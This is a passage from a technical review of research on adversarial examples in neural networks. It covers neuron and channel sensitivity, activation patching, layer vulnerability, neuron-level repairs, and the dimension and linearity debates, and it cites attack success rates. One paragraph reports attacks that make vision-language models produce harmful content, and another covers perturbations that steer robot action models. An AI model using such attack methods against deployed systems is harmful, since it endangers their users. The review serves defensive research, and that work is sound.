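Their attack chooses a sensitive neuron, calculates the output the network would give if that neuron alone moved by Δ, and searches for an input perturbation that produces this output. The versions with 4 or 16 neurons attack each neuron separately and succeed if any attack works. The table gives success rates for max-norm budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

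| Network | PGD | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a sensitivity penalty | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 62.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% |

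On the ordinary ImageNet network, targeting one neuron worked almost as well as attacking the whole model. On CIFAR-10, it worked about a third as often, and the attack needed 16 attempts with different neurons to match PGD.

Even the ImageNet result doesn't show that the error passes through one neuron. The attack's objective compares final outputs, so the perturbation can reach the desired output by changing many other neurons. Suri and Evans also found that attacks targeting some neurons with very high Δ still succeeded, even though those neurons' outputs hardly vary across the dataset. Those attacks probably worked because the target neurons gave the search a wrong output to move toward.

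Suri and Evans hoped to make networks robust by removing sensitive neurons, but no amount of removal improved robustness without reducing accuracy. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered clean accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference to either.

They then added a training penalty that discourages the network from relying heavily on any single neuron. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 92.9%, against 93.0% for the ordinary network, and PGD's success rate fell by half. Suri and Evans concluded that their network resisted max-norm attacks better than the adversarially trained one. Their own neuron attacks contradict this. With 16 neurons, these attacks fooled the penalised network 66.9% of the time, so PGD had evidently missed many adversarial examples.

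### Three channels out of sixteen

Sensitivity scores show which parts of a network change during an attack, or which could change its answer, but not which parts are responsible for a particular attack's effect. Coppola and Lee (2024) tested for this in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* using activation patching. They copied the activations of a few first-layer channels from a run on the attacked image into a run on the clean one, using only images the network had classified correctly.

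In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, corrupting one of the 16 channels in the first layer lowered accuracy by up to 19%. Corrupting the worst combination of three lowered it by 98%, even though the other 13 channels kept their clean values. Most of the 560 possible combinations of three had little effect. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, corrupting four of 32 channels in an EfficientNetV2 cut accuracy by more than half. The vulnerability was less concentrated in a small network that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where serious damage required corrupting almost half of the 16 channels.

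This is some of the best evidence for a bottleneck, because the corrupted channels were enough to cause the failure. But those results came from Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. When Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 test with two other attacks, they had to corrupt nearly all the channels to reduce accuracy as much. Those attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas Auto-PGD raises the loss as far as it can within a set limit on the size of the change. Part of an Auto-PGD perturbation may therefore be enough to cause an error, while all of a minimal perturbation is needed. The concentration in particular channels could partly reflect how much more Auto-PGD changes the input than an error requires.

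When Coppola and Lee measured the change in the class scores instead of accuracy, the ranking of channel combinations was similar for all three attacks. Channels whose filters had larger weights tended to rank higher, probably because larger weights multiply the perturbation more. Coppola and Lee suggest that this could guide future defences, but they did not test one.

### Wheels on a plane

At the other end of the network, neurons respond to recognisable objects, so it is easier to see what an attack does to them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They ranked them in two ways:

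- **By what the neuron contributes.** They multiplied each neuron's activation by its weight to the class score and measured how far typical values for the original class lay from those for the attacker's class.
- **By where the neuron looks.** They replaced small squares of the clean image with the matching squares of the attacked one, mapped the squares that changed the class probabilities most, and measured how much this map overlapped with the region that activates the neuron.

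In one attack that made the network classify a plane as a car, neuron 476 ranked first by contribution. It normally responded to the wheels and tails of planes, but the attack almost eliminated its response. Neuron 214, at the opposite end of the ranking, normally responded to the wheels of cars but now responded to the plane's wheels. The network still detected wheels, but through a neuron that counts as evidence for "car". When an attack made the network classify a car as a plane, the two neurons swapped roles.

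The rankings don't always pick out the same neurons. In a cat image that the network mistook for a dog, neuron 403 was among the top 25 by location, but its contribution to the scores had hardly changed. It responded to the cat's face in the clean image and to the feet in the attacked one. Li and colleagues then grouped neurons with similar behaviour and found 36 that didn't respond to the face in the attacked image. They describe this as many neurons making similar mistakes, which is closer to the additive view than the plane example is. Li and colleagues studied only chosen images, and they did not try to repair the neurons they identified.

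### Restoring one neuron at a time in GoogLeNet

The most direct search for a faulty neuron comes from *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a 2024 student report by Rathi and Yu for a Stanford course. They attacked 256 ImageNet photographs with ten steps of PGD, aiming each photograph at a random wrong label, which cut GoogLeNet's accuracy from 74.22% to zero. For each photograph, they then restored every convolutional channel to its clean output, one at a time, and measured how much of the gap between the clean and attacked results each restoration closed.

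In the example shown, the average channel had a patch effect of 0.002 and the strongest had 0.208, about a hundred times as much. Results for other photographs were similar, with the strongest channel typically 0.200 above the average. This looks very different from an error made up of a thousand equal parts.

But a channel with an effect of 0.208 accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. GoogLeNet also has roughly 7,300 convolutional channels, so an average effect of 0.002 adds up to about 15 across the network. The total can exceed 1 because the same disturbance passes through successive layers, and patching counts it again in each. Even so, the many weak channels together account for far more than the strongest one.

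The strongest channel also varied between photographs, with 184 different channels ranking first across the 256 photographs. Attacking one image towards 256 different labels produced 54 different strongest channels, so the original image alone did not determine which channel mattered. Attacking 256 images towards one label produced 87. Rathi and Yu concluded that the critical channel depends on both the image and the target label, and that GoogLeNet has no universal "adversarial" neuron.

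They also searched for circuits with an algorithm that starts from the whole network and removes any channel whose patch effect is below a threshold of 0.1. Most of the resulting circuits had two or three channels, and the largest had 11. Restoring a circuit had an average effect of 0.261, only slightly more than restoring the best single channel. Like the strongest channels, the circuits were specific to each photograph.

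The small size of these circuits is weaker evidence than it appears. If a hundred channels each contributed 0.01 to the error, each would fall below the threshold and the algorithm would remove them all. The search can therefore find a few strong channels without showing that the weak ones are unimportant.

In a last experiment, Rathi and Yu altered each attacked image slightly until its strongest channel gave nearly the same output as on the clean photograph. GoogLeNet then classified 21.86% of the images correctly. The method requires the clean photograph, so it isn't a usable defence. Almost any alteration can spoil a finely tuned perturbation, so a comparison with randomly chosen channels would help show how much of the recovery depended on choosing the strongest one.

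### Early layers or late ones

Of the 256 strongest channels in GoogLeNet, 254 were in the 32nd convolutional layer or later, and 161 were in the last 15 layers. Rathi and Yu inferred that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly at first and that attacks exploit its later layers.

Earlier work had suggested the opposite. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided VGG and ResNet networks into six blocks of layers. They trained each network normally, then reset some of the blocks and retrained them on attacked images while keeping the rest fixed. On CIFAR-10, retraining the early blocks made the networks much more robust, but retraining only the late ones did not. Conversely, when they retrained the first two blocks of an adversarially trained network on clean images, it lost its robustness but hardly any clean accuracy.

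Siddiqui and Breuel found no single critical layer within the early blocks. In a ResNet-18, the first layer gave the largest gain, but the contributions accumulated over about seven layers before levelling off. Later blocks mattered more on Imagenette and the full ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is partly because objects fill more of these larger images and partly because the later blocks contain most of the network's weights. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow also trained only part of a network against attacks. They found that every layer of an adversarially trained network contributes to its robustness, but earlier layers contribute more.

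A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that when an attack makes a ResNet152 misclassify a CIFAR-10 image, the representations in the early and intermediate layers still mostly match the original class. Attacks designed to fool one intermediate layer also had little effect on the classes indicated by earlier or later layers.

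### What retraining, probing and patching can show

These experiments seem to give conflicting results partly because they measure different things. Retraining shows which weights an engineer could change to make the network robust. Probing, which trains a simple classifier on a layer's activations, tests what information that layer contains. Patching identifies which outputs carry the difference between two particular runs.

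A layer can contain information that the network doesn't use. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) makes this distinction for models that combine images and text, and notes that only patching tests whether a layer's information influences the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision transformers that count objects. A model's count for a one-object image changed from 1 to 2 after researchers copied in middle-layer activations from a two-object image, even though those activations came from a patch that showed only one object. So even if a probe can still read "dog" in a middle layer, the layer may also be passing on evidence for other classes.

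A small numerical example shows how early and late layers can both appear responsible. Suppose "dog" leads "ostrich" by 10 points in every layer on a clean image. An attack reduces the lead by 1 point in the first layer, and each of the next four layers doubles the reduction:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the lead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Remaining lead for "dog" | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −6 |

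A probe would decode "dog" from the first four layers and "ostrich" only from the last. But if retraining halved the reduction in the first layer, the final reduction would be 8 and the network would still output "dog". The error therefore starts before layer 5, where it first becomes visible.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this kind of growth. They divided each channel's change under attack by the size of its clean output. In an ordinary VGG-16 attacked at 2/255, this relative change rose from 0.72 in the tenth convolutional layer to 1.48 in the thirteenth and last. In the adversarially trained version, it rose from only 0.12 to 0.23 between the same layers.

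Growth alone doesn't explain why retraining late layers fails, because in the numerical example, stopping the doubling in layer 5 would keep the answer correct just as well as halving the reduction in layer 1. Siddiqui and Breuel argue that, in real networks, unprotected early layers produce such unusual outputs on attacked images that later layers can't classify them consistently. In a ResNet-50, the outputs for clean and attacked images already differed noticeably after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. This is compatible with the workshop paper's findings, because an output can be unusual for a dog and still resemble "dog" more than any other class.

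In the workshop paper, an attack strong enough to fool a middle layer rarely fooled the later ones. This result is harder to reconcile with steady growth, because if each layer simply amplified the disturbance, the attack should usually fool the later layers too. Later layers seem to amplify some disturbances and suppress others, so an attack on the final answer has to use the ones they amplify.

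GoogLeNet's strongest channels may also be late ones because the test restores only one channel at a time. Its first layer has 64 channels, so restoring one leaves the perturbation in the other 63. In the ResNet-20 that Coppola and Lee studied, three corrupted channels could be enough to cause an error. If GoogLeNet is similar, restoring any single early channel would have little effect even if the whole attack depended on early channels. Restoring groups of early channels would be a fairer test.

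An attack's target label also affects which neurons it uses. Zhang and colleagues found that, across ten target labels, the most sensitive channels were largely the same in the early layers but varied widely in the late ones. This would explain why Rathi and Yu found so many different channels, since nearly all of their strongest ones were in late layers. If there are shared weak points, they are more likely to be in the early layers.

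### Repairing selected neurons

Two studies from 2025 claim much larger benefits from repairing a few neurons than Zhang and colleagues or Suri and Evans achieved. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (*DeepProv*, 2025) recorded which neurons were active on clean and attacked inputs, represented each run as a graph, and trained a second network to find the neurons and connections that distinguished attacked runs from clean ones. They changed or switched off those neurons without retraining the original network. Repairing a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average, and in some cases switching off one neuron raised it by 20%.

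Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, also tested where in a network such a repair works best. They compared the internal representations of clean and attacked images in ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 layers. The representations were nearly identical in the first three layers, diverged gradually in the middle ones and diverged sharply in the last three. Someone going by the size of the change would have chosen to repair the late layers.

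Islam and colleagues instead looked for neurons that were among the most important for attacked images but not for clean ones, and reduced their activations to a tenth. On 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 11.7% to 71.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Weakening such neurons in the first layer alone gave most of the benefit, but weakening them only in late layers left accuracy under attack near zero. Weakening neurons chosen using Imagenette images also helped on the 100-class set, raising accuracy under the same attack to 60.0%. These results are the best evidence in these studies that many attacks involve the same early neurons.

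These figures probably overstate how robust the repaired network is. The tests used only 200 images per dataset, and Islam and colleagues do not report an attack that takes the repair into account. A perturbation tuned to the original network may stop working after almost any change to that network. In one of their comparisons, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and targets no particular neurons, raised accuracy under PGD to 45.9%, against 70.3% for the repair. Targeting particular neurons therefore helped, but a large part of the gain was possible without it. The repair also helped little against FGSM, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide useful gradients from the attacker instead of removing the weakness.

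Intervening in the middle layers sometimes works better than intervening in the early ones. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) concerns attacks that make models produce harmful content, which is a different failure from a wrong label. In LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, such attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time after an intervention in the middle layers, 23.8% after one in the late layers and 26.8% after one in the early layers. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rates in the same order were 11.5%, 13.8% and 12.1%. Intervening in the middle layers gave the lowest rate in both models, but by small margins.

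### A small set of neurons that moves with the attack

The strongest recent evidence that vulnerability is concentrated in particular components comes from robotics. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which predict both the next few frames of video and the actions a robot should take. For each model, they found a single perturbation, limited to 4/255 per pixel value, that pushed the robot's movements towards a chosen target when added to every camera image. The robots' success rate, which had been above 90% in most tests, fell to almost zero.

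Dai and colleagues then estimated each neuron's contribution to the push by multiplying its change under attack by the rate at which the push changed with the neuron's value. They restored the highest-ranked neurons to their clean values on video frames they had not used for the ranking. In six models, restoring 0.36% of the feed-forward neurons in layers 10 to 29 removed between 72% and 96% of the effect, far more than the roughly 20% that the best single channel recovered in GoogLeNet. But 0.36% could still be a large number of neurons, since it would be 720 if each of those 20 layers had 10,000. A single perturbation that has to work on every frame may also rely on the same neurons more consistently than attacks made separately for each photograph.

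The size of a change was a poor guide to its importance. Dai and colleagues divided the internal disturbance into directions, ordered by their share of its energy (the squared size of the change). Directions 2 to 16 held only 11–18% of the energy, but removing them cancelled 96–99% of the effect in seven models. This is a reason to be cautious about rankings like that of Zhang and colleagues, which treat the neurons that change most as the most vulnerable.

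The critical neurons also changed when the attack did. In five of the models, the part that chooses actions can read the predicted video frames, and the attack worked mainly through those frames. Restoring their internal values removed 61–94% of the effect. Dai and colleagues then required the attack to leave the predicted video nearly unchanged. In three of the five models, the attack still worked, but mainly through the current camera image. Restoring the values for that image removed 87–99% of the effect, compared with 9–15% for the predicted frames. A defence that protected only the predicted frames would therefore have left these three models vulnerable through the current image.

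## Does high dimension or linear behaviour cause the vulnerability?

Critics dispute the linear account's claims that images are easy to attack because they have so many inputs and that a network's scores respond almost linearly to small changes in those inputs. The experiments on neurons and channels can't settle either dispute, because an error could pass through a few components whether or not the claims are true.

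### When the clean score grows too

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an attacker's effect on a linear score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Tanay and Griffin object that the clean score grows with n as well. If a larger image doubles both the clean score and the attacker's effect on it, the attack is no easier.

They tested this with a support vector machine, a linear classifier chosen to leave the widest gap between two classes. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51, and added slight noise to the images at both sizes. The classifier got 2.7% of digits wrong at either size. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, perturbations needed a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The typical change per pixel was therefore 0.164 in the small images and 0.155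 in the large ones, so the extra inputs gave the attacker almost no advantage.

Both sides can be right, depending on how the weights relate to the inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.001, as in the earlier example, and we measure pixel values from mid-grey, so they can be positive or negative. If every pixel carries some of the class signal, the pixel values lean slightly towards the signs of their weights, say by 0.02 on average. The clean score for n pixels is then n × 0.001 × 0.02. If the weights and pixel values are unrelated, their products have random signs and mostly cancel. With pixel values typically 0.25 from mid-grey, the clean score is then only about √n × 0.001 × 0.25.

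| | 784 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest shift an attacker can cause with ε = 0.007 | 0.0055 | 1.05 |
| Clean score if every pixel carries the signal | 0.016 | 3.0 |
| Budget needed to cancel that score | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clean score if weights and inputs are unrelated | 0.007 | 0.097 |
| Budget needed to cancel that score | 0.0089 | 0.00064 |

As Tanay and Griffin say, the attacker needs the same budget at both image sizes when every pixel carries the signal. This is true of an enlarged digit because interpolation copies the signal into the new pixels. When weights and inputs are unrelated, the budget falls by a factor of 14 at the larger size.

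A trained classifier's weights must be related to its inputs for it to do better than guessing, but the relation can be very weak. Its clean score has a consistent part that grows with the number of inputs, n, and a random part that grows with √n. For about 99.9% accuracy, the consistent part has to be three times the typical size of the random part. This takes an average signal of about 0.027 per pixel with 784 inputs, but only 0.0019 with 150,528. A perturbation budget of 0.0019 per pixel, half a brightness level in an ordinary image file, is then enough to cancel the signal.

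More inputs therefore allow a classifier to be accurate while relying on signals that an attacker can easily reverse, as in the artificial task with 10,000 weak inputs, but they don't make every classifier fragile. Extra pixels should help less in photographs than the calculation suggests, because neighbouring pixels vary together and their random parts don't cancel as well.

Tanay and Griffin also devised a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker who follows the gradient has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and by then a person would also hesitate between the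 classes. All 5,000 pixels on the right contribute as much to the clean score as they do to the attack.

The problem is very artificial, as they admit. It refutes only a strong reading of the linear account, since Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. But it does show that we can't use the linear account to predict which linear classifiers will have adversarial examples.

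### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose that the vulnerability depends on the angle of the decision boundary. Real images hardly vary in some directions. The boundary can tilt along one of these directions without changing many of the classifier's answers, but the tilt brings it much closer to every image.

Suppose each image has two properties, a and b. The two classes centre on a = 1 and a = −1, while b is unrelated to the class and varies by about 0.001 from image to image. A classifier that uses the score a is robust, because an attacker has to change a by 1 to move a typical image to the boundary. A second classifier uses the score a + 10b. On clean images, the extra term is about 0.01, so the two classifiers nearly always agree. But an attacker can move a typical image to the second classifier's boundary by changing b by 0.1, which is a hundred times its normal variation.

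The deviation angle measures the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. A classifier that picks the class with the nearer average has an angle of 0°, and the one that uses a + 10b has an angle of about 84°. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, its distance from each average is proportional to the cosine of the deviation angle. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the variance along the tilt is a millionth of the variance across the classes, tilting from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers. The same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the averages.

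Ilyas and colleagues argue that a narrow direction is dangerous because it separates the classes well. In boundary tilting, the narrow direction may carry no information about the class. There would then be no good reason for a classifier to give it weight, and Tanay and Griffin attribute that weight to overfitting. To show this, they replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, which no rule can classify reliably. With regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, the deviation angle was about 3°. Without it, the classifier used tiny accidental differences to fit every noise image in the training set, and the angle rose to 87°. Although this classifier was linear, its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those for GoogLeNet.

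The same thing happened with handwritten 3s and 7s. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation, the angle grew from about 4° to 83°. The test error fell at first, so some of the tilt was useful. Then the error rose, and the weights increasingly followed directions in which the digits hardly vary. In the most extreme case, they first rescaled the data so that every direction had equal variance. The classifier still misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but perturbations with a 2-norm of around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its output. All these classifiers were linear and had 784 inputs, so neither linearity nor the number of inputs can account for the differences in their vulnerability.

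Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks are fragile for a similar reason. But overfitting to one training set can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples also transfer between networks trained on different images.

### Larger images and leftover weights

The test with enlarged digits used a linear classifier. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, got a different result with convolutional networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels on a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images was the same at all sizes, but the larger images were easier to attack. The sum of the absolute gradient entries, which determines how much damage a small max-norm attack can do, grew as the square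 root of the number of input values.

Their theory predicts this growth for networks that have not yet been trained. Engineers usually give a neuron with d inputs random starting weights of typical size 1/√d, so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer. An attacker who moves every input by ε then shifts the neuron's sum by about d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d, while the sum without the attack stays about the same size as d grows. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the average size of the weights fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for a wide class of ReLU networks at the start of training, almost regardless of architecture, and their experiments suggest that training preserves it.

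Copied pixels add no information, but training doesn't correct this because the copies are equal in every training image, so only the sum of their weights affects the output. Suppose a neuron receives four copies of one pixel with weights of 3, −2, 1 and −1. On training images, it behaves as if it received the pixel once with a weight of 1. An attacker can change each copy separately by up to ε, for a total effect of (3 + 2 + 1 + 1)ε = 7ε. The support vector machine avoids this because its penalty on large weights favours four weights of 0.25, which limit the effect to ε.

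A theorem in Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, shows how such weights can survive training in two-layer networks when the training data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace of the input space. Training changes the first-layer weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. The part of each weight vector outside the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, which tilts the decision boundary and leaves the network sensitive to changes along directions in which the data never vary. Copied pixels also confine images to a subspace, so leftover random weights could explain why the networks became more fragile and the support vector machine did not.

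Adversarial training does supply inputs from outside the subspace. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, stronger adversarial training weakened the effect of image size and eventually removed it. The networks achieved the same balance of accuracy and robustness at every size, as though they had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32. But accuracy on clean images began to fall when the training was strong enough to remove the effect.

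*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also attributes fragility more to the direction of the gradient than to its size. Its simplest example has d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. For each label, a linear network must output 1 at that label's point and 0 at all the other points. The weights for that label must therefore be at right angles to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one possible direction. A typical point has length √d but extends only about 1 unit in that direction, so a perturbation of roughly constant size changes the answer however large d is.

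A classifier that picks the nearest training point uses every direction and tolerates changes of up to about √(2d)/2, or about 39 in 3,072 dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that worst-case changes are far more harmful than random ones for both classifiers, so this gap can't by itself explain why networks are unusually fragile. Random points with one label each are a poor model of photographs, but the example shows that a classifier can be robust in high dimension. Two rules that classify the same training points correctly can differ in robustness by a factor of about √d.

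### Attacks on part of an image

Another way to test the effect of dimension is to keep the network and its images fixed and limit which inputs the attacker can change. The clean score then stays the same, so the objection about growing scores doesn't apply. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran PGD on random subsets of pixel values and on other random subspaces, for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

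In a linear model, an attacker who controls a quarter of the inputs needs about four times the max-norm budget to cause the same shift as an attacker who controls all of them. Under a 2-norm budget, the attacker needs only twice as much, because the largest possible shift depends on the length of the part of the gradient that the attacker can use. Godfrey and colleagues found that the deep networks followed both rules closely. The success curves for different shares of the dimensions nearly coincided when the researchers multiplied each max-norm budget by the attacker's share, or each 2-norm budget by the square root of that share. Success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the dimensions.

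This is good evidence that an attack's effect adds up over many inputs and that, on average, no small group of them is essential. Fawzi and colleagues had already found the square-root rule for the smallest perturbation in the 2-norm. The max-norm result adds the rule for FGSM and most PGD attacks. Godfrey and colleagues also suggest that limiting an attack to d dimensions is equivalent to using d-dimensional data. That doesn't follow, because reducing the size of the images may also reduce the clean score.

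An attacker who chooses which pixels to change can do better than one who changes a random subset, and some attacks succeed by changing a few pixels by a large amount. Such attacks fit the linear formula but not the idea of many tiny changes. If all weights have size 0.001, changing one input from black to white moves the score by at most 0.001, so a shift of 1 needs 1,000 inputs. A single input with a weight of 1 can produce the same shift alone.

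One of the classifiers that Tanay and Griffin trained came close to this. They had rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, a common way to prepare data, so a few pixels near the edge of the image, where ink is rare, dominated the weights. The classifier got only 1.2% of test digits wrong, but an attacker could change its answer by altering pixels outside the digit. Here it makes sense to blame particular inputs. The argument from many small changes applies when an attacker can change each pixel only slightly and the gradient is spread over many pixels.

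### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at dimension differently again. They measure the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the set's dimension from how widely the samples vary in each direction:

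dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere gives a dimension of 3. Variances of 10, 10 and 0.1 give about 2, because the third direction has so little variance compared with the other two.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the real photographs in a class had about 10. In an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each class had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while the photographs had about 20. CLIP, which matches images with text, gave equally high figures, and a string of random letters matched as large a set of images as "a photo of a bedroom" did. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment. They argue that adversarial examples exist because each class fills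 so much of image space that every image lies close to every class.

A toy calculation supports the general idea. If a class is an ellipsoid placed at random in 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random image to it falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's own dimension increases from very low to 3,072. But even the smaller figure is a distance of about 7, and a max-norm limit of 8/255 allows an image to move a Euclidean distance of at most about 1.7. The classes in the toy model are therefore still too far apart for a standard attack.

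Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes had higher robust accuracy, and their classes were also further from random images. Even the most robust networks had an average class dimension of about 250. In the few classes with the lowest dimensions, some samples looked like real horses, dogs or deer instead of noise. Adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, so the correlation doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Robust networks are also less confident, typically giving correct answers 60–70% confidence on test images. A 90% confidence threshold is therefore stricter for them, which may account for part of the difference in dimension.

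High dimension can't be sufficient for fragility, either. In the half-noise problem, the classifier's "white" class contains every image whose right half is lighter than mid-grey on average, including vast numbers of noise images. This set extends in all 10,000 dimensions, yet a black image must change drastically to enter it. One of the 18 networks reached 43% robust accuracy even though its classes had dimensions between about 1,400 and 3,000. An attacker's success depends on how close a class's boundary comes to real photographs, though a class that fills much of image space can be a sign of fragility.

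### Many bends on a nearly straight path

The dispute over linearity concerns the path from a clean image to its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that this path crosses many linear regions in a ReLU network, and the network's output can bend wherever a unit switches on or off. In one large convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the longer line from a black image to a test image had about 14,000 linear pieces on average.

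Ordinary networks usually bend more often in attack directions than in random ones, but for about a quarter of the images, the attack direction had no more bends than the random one. The median ratio of bends in the attack direction to bends in the random direction was 1.36 after ordinary training and 0.98 with DiffAI, which trains against guaranteed bounds on the worst case.

A path with many bends can still be nearly straight if the bends are tiny. Suppose a score's slope starts at 1 and changes by 0.001, up or down at random, at each of 100 bends. The final slope typically differs from 1 by only about 0.01. If every bend instead raises the slope by 0.02, the slope triples, even though both paths have 101 linear pieces.

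Sotoudeh and Thakur also measured an average change of over 250% in the gradient, but a score can rise steadily even when the gradient changes that much. For example, if the gradient for two pixels is (1, 1), FGSM raises both pixels and the score rises at a rate of 2. If the gradient then changes to (3.5, −1.5) partway along, the change is 2.5 times as long as the original gradient, or 250%, but the score still rises at a rate of 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 in the direction of the attack.

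But the attack is no longer the best one, because raising the first pixel and lowering the second would now increase the score at a rate of 5. Attacks that recalculate the gradient, such as PGD, can exploit this, but FGSM cannot. So FGSM can succeed, and PGD can do better, even when the gradient changes a lot. Such a change contradicts the claim that one gradient determines the best attack, but it does not show how close to linear the response is along FGSM's path.

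### Nearly linear at a middle scale

Proofs for random networks make this distinction precise. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, don't require the gradient to stay exactly constant. They require it to change by much less than its own length anywhere within the distance needed for an attack:

length of [∇f(x) − ∇f(x + v)] ≪ length of ∇f(x)

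where f is the network's output and v is any change up to that distance. Individual units still switch and the gradient still jumps, but in a wide layer the total effect of the jumps is small. They proved that random ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers almost always meet this condition if none of the layers is too narrow. As in the two-layer networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied, one small step is then enough to reverse the sign of the output.

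Depth matters in these proofs because if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network can give almost the same output for every input, which rules out adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that the ordinary trained networks they tested do not, since a change of 250% is far from small.

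Melamed and colleagues tested trained networks and distinguished three scales of distance from an input. At the smallest scale, no unit switches on or off, so a ReLU network is exactly linear, while at the largest it is highly nonlinear. They argue that the network is almost linear at the intermediate scale, which includes the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Their attack, MALT, uses this assumption to choose which wrong classes to target. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. MALT also takes into account how quickly changing the image closes the gap between each wrong class's score and the correct class's. If one class is 2 points behind and gains 1 point per unit of change, it needs a change of 2. A class that is 5 points behind but gains 10 per unit needs only 0.5, so it is the better target. MALT does this calculation once, at the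 clean image, for the 100 highest-scoring classes, then runs a multi-step attack targeting the best nine.

MALT fooled nine robust networks on every image that AutoAttack did, and fooled eight of them on a few more. It lowered the accuracy of one ImageNet network to 59.84%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack, and ran about five times faster. In one case, it succeeded by targeting a class with only the 52nd-highest score. The gradient at the clean image was thus good enough to identify vulnerable classes. This is a modest test of linearity, because the ranking of classes can be right even if the predicted distances are wrong, and the attack still recalculates the gradient at each step.

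Melamed and colleagues also measured the change in the gradient directly, on one robust network each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The change was very small in random directions and larger in attack directions, where small changes accumulated. The average change was about the same for both networks, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many inputs. In the examples they show, the class scores stayed close to the straight lines given by the first gradient, but curved more for an image that AutoAttack had failed on.

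These results are consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's because the networks were different. Melamed and colleagues tested only networks trained to resist attack, and both kinds of robust training that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined made networks more linear. Good evidence that robust networks are nearly linear doesn't show that near-linearity makes ordinary networks fragile.

### Straightness and steepness

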